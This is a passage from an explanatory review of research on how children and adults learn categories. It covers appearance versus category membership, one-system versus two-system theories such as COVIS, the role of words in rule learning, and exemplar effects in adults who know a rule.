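The 3- and 4-year-olds chose the look-alike more often than chance, and the 4- and 5-year-olds showed no overall preference. From age 6 or 7, children reliably chose the category match. One younger child who chose the look-alike said that "even though they don't have the same head, they're the same". A 6- or 7-year-old explained the opposite choice by saying that the two bugs had the same head.

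That second answer points to a weakness in the design, because head shape is visible and older children could have chosen the young bug by matching heads. The experiment shows that children give more weight to the feature they have learned is important as they get older, but it can't show on its own that they think about the kind of animal the feature indicates. Badger and Shapiro also excluded the answers of 34 of the 57 nursery children, who didn't sort the bugs accurately enough, so the youngest group was unusual.

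Badger and Shapiro ruled out two other explanations. Another 48 children chose in much the same way when the category match was an adult too, so the young children weren't just pairing the two adults because they were the same age. Badger and Shapiro also made some look-alikes identical to the first bug except for the head, and others much less similar. The closer look-alikes drew more choices, but by about the same amount at every age, so the older children weren't simply better at resisting a tempting look-alike.

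*Category structure affects the developmental trajectory of children's inductive inferences*, by Badger and Shapiro, is a larger follow-up with 403 children aged 4 to 9. The study compared rules about a single feature with rules about two features. Some children learned to tell insects apart by head shape, while others had to compare the sizes of an insect's jaws and sting. The children also learned to tell two kinds of digger apart, either by the type of wheel or by comparing the sizes of the front loader and the rear digging arm.

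Category choices rose from 39% at ages 5 to 6 to 50% at 6 to 7, 70% at 7 to 8 and 72% at 8 to 9. Children followed the category 65% of the time with single-feature rules and 42% with comparisons. Most children preferred the category match from age 6 or 7 with a single feature, and about a year later with a comparison. The change is less smooth for any one child than these averages suggest. Individual scores varied widely, and in the earlier study most children clearly favoured either looks or the category, so an average of 50% mostly reflects a mixture of the two groups.

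The 7-year-olds in the 2015 experiments fit this timing. When they had only the finger-and-button rule, they followed looks as much as the younger children did. When they also heard about animals and machines, half of the 24 7-year-olds consistently followed the category and a third consistently followed looks. Of the 24 children aged 4 and 5 who heard the same story, only one consistently followed the category and sixteen followed looks. This is the clearest evidence here that conceptual information starts to matter later than visual information, because the creatures and the rule stayed the same while the story changed.

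Even so, the age of "6 or 7" applies to a particular kind of task. Four- and five-year-olds followed the category 66% of the time when the experimenter pointed out the patterned antennae, while children of the same age showed no preference with Sandbugs and Rockbugs. Comparing jaws and stings was so hard that 39 of the 42 youngest children failed to sort the insects well enough to be included. The shift comes a year later when the rule is harder, so it can't depend only on children realising that categories matter.

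### What children know about real things

Researchers can control what a child has seen by using invented creatures, but the child then can't use most of what they know. Frank Keil instead told children stories in which a familiar animal's looks conflict with its biology, like the one about the raccoon and the skunk. Gelman and Markman report that the youngest children went by looks. Children didn't treat internal structure as important for deciding what an animal is until about second grade, at age 7 or 8.

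This result is compatible with the shark experiment, in which 4-year-olds often went against appearances, because the tasks were different. Gelman and Markman told children that the shark was a fish, so the children only had to decide what followed from that. Keil's children had to work out the category themselves, which meant knowing that an animal's heart or parents matter more than its stripes. A 4-year-old could accept that fish breathe the same way and still not know what makes something a fish.

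Younger children may also find it harder to follow what they hear. If a spoken fact changes how 5-year-olds sort animals but not how 2-year-olds do, that difference alone doesn't show whether the 2-year-olds prefer to go by looks or had trouble understanding or remembering the fact.

The information children rely on also depends on what they are sorting. In *Domain differences in the weights of perceptual and conceptual information*, Diesendruck and Peretz (2013) asked 128 3-year-olds and 192 5-year-olds to place unfamiliar animals and artifacts (things people make) in one of two categories. They set an item's looks against information about its insides, what its maker intended it to be, or its name. Insides mattered more for animals than for artifacts among 5-year-olds, but 3-year-olds showed no such difference. The maker's intention mattered more for artifacts at both ages. Names, tested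 only with 5-year-olds, also mattered more for artifacts.

These differences are hard to explain if conceptual information has no influence before the age of 6 or 7. They are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory that names are features, in which a shared name should add as much similarity between two animals as between two tools. But Badger and Shapiro found no reliable difference between insects and diggers, and Godwin and Fisher found none between familiar animals and objects. Diesendruck and Peretz used a different task, however, asking what a thing was, while the others asked which things shared a hidden property. Badger and Shapiro also gave the insects' heads and the diggers' wheels equally useful functions, which may have removed a difference that children would normally expect.

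Tarlowski (2018), in *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences*, used toys to separate looks from category, since a toy horse looks like a horse but isn't an animal. He showed children photographs of a real animal, a very different real animal, and a toy that looked like the first animal, and asked which of the other two shared an internal feature with the first. The children tended to choose the other animal, but with vehicles and toy vehicles they had no general preference for the real one. Nobody gave them names or pointed out the features that distinguish animals from toys, so the aids to attention in Gelman and Davidson's experiment can't explain the result. A general dislike of fakes can't explain it either, because that would apply to toy vehicles too.

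Children might still reach these answers without reasoning about the category "animal". Fisher and her colleagues have proposed that young children compare everything they know about two things, including facts they can't see. A horse and a fish both eat, breathe and have babies, and a rocking horse does none of these. On this account, conceptual information affects children's choices early because the facts they know about particular things make those things seem more alike, and children become able to reason from the category itself later.

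This would also explain why experience matters. In an earlier study, Tarlowski let children choose which of many photographed things shared an animal's internal features. The children of biology experts distinguished between another horse and a rocking horse, while other children were as likely to choose the rocking horse as the real one.

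## How do children come to learn verbal rules, and what do words add?

In the ziblet experiments, 4- and 5-year-olds sorted new creatures almost perfectly after an adult told them the rule. Outside the laboratory, children often have to work out a rule from examples and corrections, which is much harder. Some experiments have found no sign that 5-year-olds can do this, even when the rule is about a single visible feature.

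Psychologists disagree about why children struggle to learn verbal rules. Some think that rules depend on a separate verbal system that matures slowly. Others think that children learn rules the same way they learn other categories, but with less attention and memory than adults have.

### One system or two?

The best-known theory with two systems is COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems", which Gregory Ashby and his colleagues proposed in 1998. In the verbal system, the learner picks a feature, forms a rule such as "striped tails go on the left", holds it in working memory, and tries another rule if that one gives too many wrong answers. The implicit system learns by trial and error to connect a thing's whole appearance with a response. Dopamine provides the training signal, as *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning*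 explains. People can learn a category this way without being able to say what its members have in common.

Both systems learn at the same time, and the more successful one tends to determine the answer, although adults start with a bias towards the verbal one. The verbal system relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, which keeps developing into adulthood, while the implicit system relies on deeper brain structures that seem to mature during childhood. COVIS therefore predicts that children will do worse than adults on verbal rules but about as well on categories that no simple rule describes.

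In 2008, Minda, Desroches and Church compared how 3-, 5- and 8-year-olds and adults learn category rules. Rabi and Minda report in *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* (2014) that the children learned single-feature rules about as well as the adults but did worse on disjunctive rules, which combine features with an "or", such as "white squares or black triangles". Adults performed more like children when a second task taxed their working memory, and children performed more like adults when the learning task was less demanding.

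The children also matched the adults on categories without a simple rule, as COVIS predicts. But critics point out that everyone had only 48 trials. If implicit learning is slow, that may be too little practice for adults to do better than the children. Huang-Pollock, Maddox and Karalunas (2011), in *Development of implicit and explicit category learning*, gave 8- to 12-year-olds and adults 400 trials, and the adults did better on both kinds of category.

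### When can children find a rule by themselves?

Rabi and Minda studied rule learning across a wider range of ages, with 99 children aged 4 to 11 and 53 adults. Participants saw striped "crystal balls" and had to work out whether each belonged to a blue or a green wizard. Balls with few stripes belonged to one wizard and balls with many to the other. The tilt of the stripes also varied but didn't affect which wizard owned the ball. After each of the 80 answers, the computer showed whether it was right.

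The researchers then compared each person's answers with those expected from someone who used the number of stripes, used the tilt, or guessed.

| Age | Correct on the last 20 trials | Answers best described by the stripe rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 46% | 0% of children |
| 6–7 | 57% | 21% |
| 8–9 | 75% | 53% |
| 10–11 | 85% | 74% |
| Adults | 86% | 81% |

Almost everyone else's answers looked like guesses. Only one child, a 6-year-old, consistently used the tilt, so the younger children weren't sticking to the wrong rule. They may have tried one rule after another, which would look like guessing.

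Children who did find the rule were right 78% of the time over the whole task, compared with 80% for adults who did. Rabi and Minda take this to mean that children and adults differ mostly in finding the rule. That seems plausible, but the scores are similar partly because a child had to apply the rule fairly consistently to count as using it.

None of the youngest group found this rule, even though 3-year-olds in the 2008 study learned rules about one feature. Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues (2023), in *Nameability Supports Rule-based Category Learning in Children and Adults*, suggest that it matters how easily children can pick out the feature. The spacing of stripes is less obvious than size or colour. The crystal balls also varied continuously, so a child who noticed the stripes still had to find the boundary between "few" and "many".

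Rabi and Minda also tested working memory, by asking people to repeat strings of digits forwards and backwards, and inhibition, for example by asking which way an arrow pointed when the arrows beside it pointed the other way. Working memory statistically accounted for about 31% of the link between age and accuracy, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Inhibition didn't reliably account for any of it. Among children aged 6 to 11, the correlation between repeating digits forwards and accuracy was 0.27, or 0.18 after the researchers controlled for age. So the evidence for working memory is correlational and suggestive at best. The 2008 study in which adults did two things at once is better evidence that memory load matters, because the researchers changed the load themselves.

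### What do children do when either strategy works?

In the crystal-ball task, only a rule about stripes gave the right answers. Categories that children can learn either by a rule or by overall similarity are a better test of which strategy they prefer.

Rabi and Minda (2014), in *Perceptual Category Learning*, used drawings of fish that lived in either an aquarium or a fishbowl. The fish varied in five features. People could classify every fish correctly by a single feature, such as the pattern on the tail, or by overall similarity, because each fish shared at least four of its five features with the typical fish from its home. Rabi and Minda then used new fish to test which strategy people had learned.

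Of the 33 adults who learned the categories, 19 followed the perfect feature and four followed overall similarity. Of the 28 children, whose average age was about five and a half, seven followed the perfect feature, five followed another single feature, and none followed overall similarity. The other 16 didn't fit any of these strategies and seemed to mix them.

Adults' preference for the rule fits COVIS. But if the implicit system dominates in young children, at least some should have sorted by overall similarity. In a second experiment, 4- and 5-year-olds looked at irregular shapes that were all distortions of one prototype, then judged whether new shapes belonged with them. Like adults, they accepted the prototype most readily and random shapes least. So children this age can judge overall similarity when there is no obvious rule, but they don't necessarily prefer to sort that way when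 a rule is available.

Older children may rely on rules too much. In *Auditory and visual category learning in children*, Roark, Lescht and colleagues (2022) had 29 children, aged 7 to 12, learn categories of striped patterns and of sounds. In some tasks a single feature separated the categories, and in others the children had to combine two. They overwhelmingly used rules about one feature, even when such a rule couldn't sort every item correctly. Huang-Pollock and colleagues also used two-feature tasks, and they attribute children's poorer scores on them to the same habit.

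Defenders of COVIS propose that the prefrontal cortex also controls the switch from an unsuccessful rule to the implicit system, so children get stuck on rules because that switch is immature. This might be true, but it makes the theory hard to test with children. If children did as well as adults on categories without a rule, that would support COVIS because the implicit system matures early, but if they did worse, that would also support it because switching matures late.

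### Can better attention explain the change?

*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* describes whether people have one category-learning system or two as perhaps the field's most enduring dispute. It says that, on the one-system view, a single explicit system can explain how people learn both kinds of category. More simply, one process could produce both the children's and the adults' answers if the attention weights in the similarity formula changed.

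As with the blackbird, shifting attention to one feature can reverse the answer. Suppose a new fish has the tail of a fishbowl fish, which is the deciding feature, but matches a typical aquarium fish on the other four features. If a learner compares it with the typical fish from each home and weights all five features equally, the probability of answering "fishbowl" is about 14% (with c = 3). If the tail gets a weight of 0.8 and the other features 0.05 each, the probability rises to about 86%.

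A child who learns to focus on one feature and ignore the rest would appear to move from similarity to rules through a change in attention alone, without gaining a new system. This doesn't show that COVIS is wrong to propose two systems, but a shift from using many features to using one can't establish that they exist. Sorting by a single feature doesn't prove that a learner has a verbal rule either. Pigeons almost never use all the available features, and they presumably have no verbal rules.

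Visser and Raijmakers (2012), in *Developing Representations of Compound Stimuli*, tested more directly whether children favour similarity. They first taught school-age children and adults about each feature separately, so that nobody would overlook one, and then gave them categories they could learn by a rule or by similarity. They also measured response times, since checking several features one by one should take longer than checking one feature or judging overall similarity. Children showed no bias towards overall similarity. Even those who used several features seemed to check them analytically, and the main change with age was that children applied their strategies more efficiently and consistently.

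Visser and Raijmakers still assume two systems, but their result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the implicit one dominates early on. The results of Roark and colleagues also cast doubt on that idea. Children who did well on one-feature categories tended to do well on two-feature ones, with a correlation of 0.53 for the striped patterns and 0.43 for the sounds. A single shared learning process would produce these correlations, but so would differences in how hard the children tried.

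### Dense and sparse categories

Sloutsky's theory also gives attention the central role, but it starts from the idea that categories differ in how much their members have in common. Cats resemble one another in shape, size, fur, movement and sound, so a learner who notices almost any of these features will make some progress. Members of a category like "accelerated motion" share very little. It includes both a planet going round a sun and a cat chasing a mouse, and almost all their visible features are irrelevant to the category.

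Kloos and Sloutsky (2008), in *What's Behind Different Kinds of Kinds*, call the first kind of category dense and the second sparse. They define density as

D = 1 − H_within / H_between

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the features are. H_within is the entropy among members of the category, and H_between is the entropy among members and non-members together. If members are all alike, H_within is zero and the density is 1. If members vary as much as the whole set, the density is zero.

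Kloos and Sloutsky's sparse category was a version of the ziblets that always had short tails. The creatures varied in six features, each with two equally common values and therefore an entropy of 1 bit. All six features varied across ziblets and non-ziblets together, giving 6 bits, but only five varied among the ziblets, giving 5 bits. Kloos and Sloutsky also count how each pair of features varies together, at half weight because relations are harder to notice. This adds 15 bits for all the creatures and 12.5 bits for the ziblets, bringing the totals to 21 and 17.5 bits. The density is therefore 1 − 17.5/21, or about 0.17. In their dense category, all six features distinguished ziblets from other creatures, so the density was 1.

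Sixty adults and 49 children aged 4 and 5 learned one of these categories. Some saw sixteen ziblets one at a time, with no explanation. Others saw no ziblets but heard a description, such as "Ziblets have a short tail", with pictures of the features it mentioned. Both children and adults learned the dense category better from examples and the sparse one better from the description. From examples alone, adults learned something about the sparse category, but children showed no sign of learning it.

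A sentence can thus teach a 4-year-old a category that sixteen examples can't. Words help a lot here, but the comparison is a bit lopsided. Children who heard a description saw no whole creatures, and the description of the dense category was a long list to remember. The examples were all ziblets, so children who saw them couldn't discover that other creatures had long tails.

In another experiment, Kloos and Sloutsky tested whether people who learned the dense category had relied on only one of its features. They gave ziblets a single feature from the other kind, such as its tail, and gave the other kind a single ziblet feature. Even the swapped feature that influenced a person most determined their answers less reliably than the full set of features had before. This was true of children and adults, so both had used more than one feature.

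### Do children remember the rule or the creature?

Kloos and Sloutsky next gave everyone both the description and the examples, followed by a surprise memory test. People who had stored mainly the rule should wrongly recognise new creatures that fit it, even if they look different from the old ones, while people who had stored mainly appearances should wrongly recognise new creatures that look like the old ones. The errors indicated that adults had stored appearances for the dense category and the rule for the sparse one, while children had stored appearances for both.

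This is good evidence that children and adults remember sparse categories differently, but it doesn't mean that the children lacked the rule. A child may use a short tail to decide what is a ziblet and still remember the whole creature, just as the children in the induction task ignored the rule they had used to sort ziblets.

It also isn't evidence that children store exemplars. A new creature can seem familiar because it resembles particular creatures in memory, resembles an average of them, or has many features that were common in training. These are all forms of overall similarity, so telling them apart would require test items for which they predict different answers, such as a creature that closely resembles one unusual ziblet but is far from the average.

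Deng and Sloutsky have proposed that young children spread their attention over many features, while older children and adults select the most useful one. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* describes one of their experiments, in which 4-year-olds, 7-year-olds and adults learned to tell two species of alien apart. One feature predicted the species perfectly and the others only moderately well, so selecting one feature and spreading attention could both work, to different degrees. Young children are sometimes better than adults at remembering features that don't matter for the category, which makes sense if they never learned to ignore them.

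The fish experiment doesn't fit this account well, though. When Rabi and Minda showed people one feature at a time and asked which home it went with, adults were right 84% of the time and children only 64%. If the children had spread their attention over all five features, we might expect them to know more about each. Perhaps they saw the features but didn't learn which home each went with, since it's easier to remember that some fish had pointed mouths than where those fish lived.

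### Does it help to have a name for a feature?

If children struggle to find the feature that matters, words might help by picking it out. In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten argue that learning and using words helps to create categories, rather than just matching words to categories people already have. A word like "red" gives the learner a more compact guess to test and remember than a phrase like "that yellowish-greenish one".

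In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) taught adults categories of colours or shapes. The rules were equally simple, but some used features that English speakers find easy to name and others used features that are harder to name. People learned faster and more accurately when the features were easy to name. The smallest effect in these experiments was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

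Zettersten and colleagues then gave the colour task to 97 children aged 4 to 6 and another 90 adults. The children saw three-coloured discs, described as snacks, and decided which of two aliens would want each one. One segment always indicated the right alien, while the other two did so 75% of the time. The decisive colours were red and brown for half the participants, and chartreuse and mauve for the rest. In a large online survey, two people picked at random gave the red the same name about 70% of the time, but agreed on a name for the chartreuse only about 6% of the time.

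Adults learned the easily named colours much better than the harder-to-name ones, by 1.06 standard deviations. In the last block of training, children also did better with the easily named colours, by 0.57 standard deviations. Among the children who got the harder colours, those who knew more of the difficult colour words learned better.

Another possible explanation is that red and brown are easier to tell apart than chartreuse and mauve. The researchers had chosen the colours to be about equally distinct, and adults took broadly similar times to judge whether two colours were the same, but nobody ran that check with children. Red and brown are also more familiar, and a familiar colour may be easier to remember even without its name. The link with children's own colour words is weak evidence against these explanations, because all the children in that comparison saw the same colours. But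 a child who knows the word "mauve" may also have paid more attention to colours, or have a larger vocabulary and a better memory.

### Does it help to name the category?

The words in those experiments named features, but in 2007 Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland tested names for the categories themselves. Adults learned which aliens to approach and which to avoid, and found out after each choice whether they were right. Some then also got a made-up name for that kind of alien. The names added no information beyond the feedback, but people who got them learned faster than people who didn't.

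The names may have made the difference between the two kinds more definite, or they may have helped only because any additional fact about a category gives people another way to remember it. A follow-up experiment counts against the second explanation, since learning a non-verbal association for each kind didn't help people learn the categories faster. But the names and the non-verbal associations may not be well matched, because adults have had a lifetime of practice attaching words to things.

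Lupyan's own explanation is the label-feedback hypothesis, which *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes as the idea that a word temporarily changes how its user processes what they see. Once someone has learned the word "green", seeing a green object activates the word, which makes the colour look more like a typical green. If this is right, names do more than help people remember a guess.

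Names don't help equally at every age. *Effects of Linguistic Labels on Visual Attention in Children and Young Adults* reports that names helped 8-year-olds and adults attend to the features that matter in sparse categories. It is unclear whether names do this for younger children, and infants sometimes learn visual categories better in silence, because sounds can disrupt their processing of what they see. However, names for relations between things can help quite early. Zettersten and colleagues describe a study by Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner in which 2- to 4-year-olds had to match pairs of objects by whether the two objects in each pair were the same or different. The children succeeded only after training with words such as "same".

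### What happens when people can't use words?

If adults rely on words to apply rules, they should do worse when a second task occupies their verbal system. Rabi and Minda cite several experiments, including the one from 2008, in which a second task that uses working memory impaired rule learning. But a task that occupies the verbal system usually takes up attention too. To show that words matter, researchers have to compare a verbal task with an equally demanding non-verbal one and find that the verbal task does more harm, specifically to rule learning.

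Lupyan and Daniel Mirman compared people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, with healthy people of similar education. Participants had to pick out objects that belonged together. Some groups of objects shared many features, as animals do, and others shared only one, such as being yellow. The people with aphasia had particular difficulty with the groups that shared a single feature, as one would expect if a word like "yellow" helps people ignore everything else about a banana and a taxi.

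A later paper, *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, found the same pattern in a group of people with severe trouble naming things. It used a version of the task that demanded less planning and self-control. But two of these people did about equally well on both kinds of object group, and well within the healthy range, despite scoring below 5 out of 60 on a standard picture-naming test. The paper argues that the brain areas for naming and for selecting a feature may just lie close together, so that one stroke often damages both. Its brain scans of healthy adults support this, since sorting objects produced little activity in language areas and much more in areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

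The two exceptions are strong evidence that people can sort by a single feature without being able to say the word for it. They are weaker evidence that words play no part, because someone who can't say "yellow" may still understand it. These adults had also known about yellow things for decades before their strokes. A child who is still working out which feature matters may get more help from a word than an adult who has used the feature all their life.

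## Do adults who know the rule still go by looks?

Children often have trouble finding a rule, and sometimes they ignore one they know. In 1991, the psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed that adults often fail to ignore what a rule leaves out, even when they hear a perfect rule at the start and don't have to find it themselves.

### Builders and diggers

Allen and Brooks used drawings of imaginary animals that varied in body shape, spots, leg length, neck length and number of legs. Some animals were "builders" and the rest were "diggers", after the way they made their homes. Participants first heard the rule, for example that a builder has at least two of three features: an angular body, spots and long legs. Neck length and number of legs didn't matter.

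Noelle recounts in *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* that people practised on eight pictures of animals, five times each. After every answer, two slides showed the animal making its home, so people could see whether they had been right. They then classified a mix of the practised animals and eight new ones, without feedback.

Each new animal had a near twin among the practised animals that differed only in whether it had spots. For instance, an animal with an angular body, spots and short legs is a builder, but the same animal without spots is a digger. Half the new animals belonged to the same category as their twin, and half to the other category.

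People classified about 80% of the new animals correctly when the twin belonged to the same category, but only about 55% when it belonged to the other. They also took longer in the second case, even when they answered correctly.

The effect almost vanished when Allen and Brooks replaced the pictures with written lists of features. One possible reason is that the lists look much alike, so a new list doesn't remind people of a particular old one. Another is that the lists use the same words as the rule, which makes the rule easier to apply.

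In *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (Allen, 1990), people usually realised at once when they had made a mistake, so they hadn't given up on the rule. The effect remained when they aimed for accuracy and answered much more slowly. Yet when Allen asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half considered the likeness to old animals. Third-grade children, who are about 8 or 9, performed very much like the adults, so this isn't a habit that people grow out of.

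### How memory for examples could produce these errors

The exemplar model can show roughly how a rule and memory might combine here. The values below are illustrative, not estimates from the experiment. Suppose people give all five features equal attention, with a sensitivity c of 8. A practised animal that differs from the new one in a single feature then has a similarity of about 0.2, and one that differs in two features has a similarity of about 0.04. Suppose also that each category has four practised animals, and that all of them except the near twin differ from the new animal in two features. (Some really differed in more.)

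If the twin belongs to the right category, the new animal's total similarity to that category is 0.2 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.32, and its total similarity to the other is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The probability of a correct answer is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.16), or 67%. If the twin belongs to the wrong category, the two totals swap and the probability falls to 33%.

Memory alone therefore gives too many errors. If people instead followed the rule on a third of the trials and relied on memory for the rest, they would get about 78% of the easier animals right (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.67) and about 56% of the tricky ones (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.33).

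| | Twin in the same category | Twin in the other category |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for examples alone | 67% | 33% |
| Rule on a third of trials, memory on the rest | 78% | 56% |
| Participants | about 80% | about 55% |

The match is close, but it isn't strong evidence for this particular mixture, because a model with several adjustable parameters can easily fit two percentages. People may also consult both the rule and their memory on the same trial, which would help explain why their correct answers to tricky animals were slow.

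Remembering examples would cause errors on the scale that Allen and Brooks found only if people also gave weight to features the rule told them to ignore. In a later version of the task, the eight practised animals covered all eight combinations of the three features in the rule, so someone who attended only to those features would find an exact match in the right category for every new animal. With c still at 8 and a weight of one third on each of the three features, the model classifies about 88% of the tricky animals correctly without using the rule.

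### How close does the resemblance have to be?

That later version comes from Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*. They noticed that the tricky animals were harder for two reasons unrelated to memory. Animals with all three builder features, or none, are especially easy because any two of those features are enough to classify them. These animals also always had a twin in the same category.

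The other reason is the order of the features in the rule. If changing an animal's spots changes its category, its other two features must point to different categories. Someone who checks the spots last will always need all three checks for a tricky animal, but only two for an animal whose category doesn't depend on its spots.

Thibaut and Gelaes moved spots to the middle of the rule and compared only animals that needed three checks. Their 24 students made errors on 10% of the tricky animals and 6% of the others, but the difference wasn't reliable. The study had a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference but could have missed a small one.

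The researchers then made the twins more alike by changing the body from round to angular, or from angular to round, without changing the spots. Ten students, who saw the pictures for only 300 milliseconds, picked these new twins as the closer match 76% of the time. The effect was now very large, with twenty other students misclassifying 45% of the tricky animals and only 3% of the others. Their correct answers took about 2.3 seconds for the tricky animals and 1.6 seconds for the others.

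The students had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them the whole time, so forgetting it can't explain these errors. The first result also suggests that memory for examples caused only part of the original gap between 80% and 55%. Both sets of twins shared four of their five features, so counting shared features doesn't capture how alike two pictures look.

Allen's results suggest another reason why the first experiment found so little. People had more trouble with the tricky animals when they saw them among mostly old ones, and Thibaut and Gelaes showed only four old animals before the new ones. Seeing the old pictures again may help people remember them.

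### Can people ignore features that don't matter?

Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002) objected instead, in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, that a rule requiring "at least two of three" features is itself a rule about similarity, because the ideal builder has all three and anything close enough also counts. People given such a rule might reasonably start comparing animals. They might also fall back on memory to save effort, because the rule is fairly complicated.

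Their own rule required an object to have all three of these features to be a member: a cross in the middle, a curly line on top and upside-down triangles on either side. Students saw twelve examples three times each, then judged 96 new objects. Only some of the new objects resembled the examples in features that weren't part of the rule.

The students were faster to accept objects that looked like the examples. In the first block of trials, they took 1,166 milliseconds for these objects and 1,276 for the others. In the last block, they took 902 and 939. The experiment showed no such effect when the rule was about just one feature.

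Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, reported four experiments of this kind. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* gives details of two of them. People made errors on only 5% to 9% of trials, although judging by similarity alone would have produced errors on 50%. They accepted familiar-looking objects 62 milliseconds faster in an experiment without feedback and 114 milliseconds faster in one with feedback. Hahn and her colleagues concluded that the effect of similarity is mandatory and not under conscious control.

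Theories in which people choose between a rule and their memory according to which works better have trouble explaining why the effect was larger with feedback. In *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, Brumby and Hahn simulated such a model. Without feedback, it roughly matched people's overall speed advantage and error rate if it relied on examples 10% of the time. With feedback, it learned to avoid examples because they often gave wrong answers, and its speed advantage for familiar-looking objects shrank to 34 milliseconds. COVIS, the theory with competing verbal and implicit systems, has the same problem. Its verbal system starts out favored and never fails in this task, so the implicit system should never take over.

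But people may have answered faster because a familiar shape is quicker to take in, not because similarity influenced their decision about category. In the 2002 experiment, students with the three-feature rule were also faster to reject rule-breaking objects that looked like the examples, in all four blocks. If resemblance had inclined them to say "yes", they should have been slower to say "no". These experiments are good evidence that people can't completely filter out irrelevant features, but weaker evidence that they use them to classify.

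This may also explain how the effect of similarity could be mandatory even though Allen found that people had some control over it. When he changed the rule so that past experience pointed to the wrong answer for nearly every animal, people relied less on similarity. Perhaps they can decide not to answer by resemblance, but can't stop a familiar picture from affecting how quickly they respond.

### What does "has feathers" look like?

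Brooks also argued that rules and looks are harder to separate than these experiments suggest. In *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, Brooks and Hannah describe asking a class how to tell that an animal is a bird. A student answered that a bird sings, flies and has feathers. When they pointed out that an opera singer in a feather boa on an aeroplane fits this rule, the student found the example picky and a bit stupid. She had meant the kinds of singing, flying and feathers that birds have.

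Doctors' rules work in much the same way. A standard description of the skin disease lichen planus includes itchy, violet, polygonal bumps, but according to Brooks and Hannah, no experienced doctor would be comfortable diagnosing it from a bump that was a perfect hexagon. Students learn from the description which features to look for, but they have to learn from patients what "polygonal" looks like in this disease.

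In the first experiment, 28 students learned to tell imaginary animals called bleebs from others called ramuses, without hearing a rule. The animals varied in their heads, bodies, markings and number of legs. Both kinds could have four legs, but a bleeb's four legs never looked like a ramus's.

The students then saw new animals with three features typical of one kind and one typical of the other. When all four features were drawn in a new way, students classified 79% of the animals correctly. When the odd feature was an exact copy of one they had seen on the other kind, they classified only 42% correctly, so a single familiar-looking feature often outweighed the three features typical of the correct kind.

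In a second experiment, 64 students first heard which four features each kind usually has. Scores rose to 91% and 81%, so the list helped a lot but didn't remove the effect. The list was less precise than Allen and Brooks's rule because nobody told the students how many features an animal needed to belong to a kind, and that uncertainty may have caused some of their errors.

A third experiment tested whether a list changes what people learn to see. The animals had six equally useful features, but students heard about only three. Students classified 80% of the new animals correctly when the odd feature was one they had heard about, compared with 97% when it wasn't. Brooks and Hannah took this to mean that the list had directed the students' attention, so they learned more about how the listed features looked.

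Part of the gap would have appeared anyway, because an animal with an odd feature from the list matches only two of the list's three items. But people also did worse overall on animals with a familiar-looking odd feature than on those with a newly drawn one (84% against 94%), and the wording of the list can't explain that difference. A verbal rule can therefore make people more sensitive to certain looks.

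### Is it a mistake to rely on examples?

Ignoring a perfect rule seems less irrational given that people rarely get one outside a laboratory. Noelle points out that teachers simplify, leave out exceptions and are sometimes wrong. Members of most categories also look alike, so a close resemblance is usually good evidence. Someone who has learned to trust a recent, similar case over a general instruction will do well most of the time, but badly in an experiment designed so that similar cases mislead.

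Noelle tested this argument with a model of memory by the psychologist John Anderson, which tries to retrieve whatever is most likely to be useful. It estimates the probability that a memory A is needed from the memory's history of use, H, and the current situation, Q:

P(A | H, Q) = P(A | H) × Π_i P(i | A) / P(i)

The first term is high for memories that people have used often and recently. The second term, a product over the features i of the current situation, is high for memories associated with those features. The rule has an advantage in the first term because people have just studied it. But a picture of an animal shares visual features with earlier pictures and none with the sentence that states the rule, so the second term favours the examples.

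With Anderson's usual settings, the model followed the rule. Even when retrieval was partly random, it made errors on only 12% of the tricky animals, while people made errors on 45%. Its error rate came close to people's, at 42%, only after Noelle let it rehearse the four memories it had used most recently. Rehearsal during practice strengthened the memories of particular animals until they were stronger than the rule. When Noelle gave the rule's terms the same link to the features as the pictures had, as if the animals were presented as lists of words, the model followed the rule again, as people did with such lists.

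This only partly supports the claim that people behave rationally. Noelle acknowledges that an optimal memory wouldn't use rehearsal, and the results also depended heavily on how strongly the model associated features with one another. In addition, the model explains errors as a failure to recall the rule, but the students in Thibaut and Gelaes's experiment had the rule on a sheet of paper and could have read it at any time. This is less of a problem for the broader argument, because someone who trusts a close resemblance may not bother to look at the paper.

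Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, studied whether 58 people benefited from knowing the best strategy in advance. Knowing the strategy helped with categories that follow a simple rule, but not with categories that depend on similarity. People seem to need examples to learn the second kind.

### Which strategy comes first when adults learn?

The adults who knew the builder rule all knew it before they started. When adults have to learn from corrections alone, researchers can see which strategy they use first. If learning anything began with going by overall looks, adults should do that first too and find rules later.

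Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, found the reverse when they tested people on new items at different points during learning. Early on, people tended to go by a single useful feature, as they would with a simple rule. Later, their answers were consistent with comparing new items to remembered examples across several features. People differed in how they generalised, and Johansen and Palmeri did not conclude that one mental system had replaced another.

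This is a problem for the idea that overall similarity always comes before rules. It is weaker evidence about visual and conceptual information, because a rule about one visible feature is still about looks. The learners used one visible feature at first and more of them later. Adults also have a lifetime of experience with tasks that have simple answers, and on the first trial they have no examples to compare anything with. Neither would be a reason to expect the same order in toddlers.

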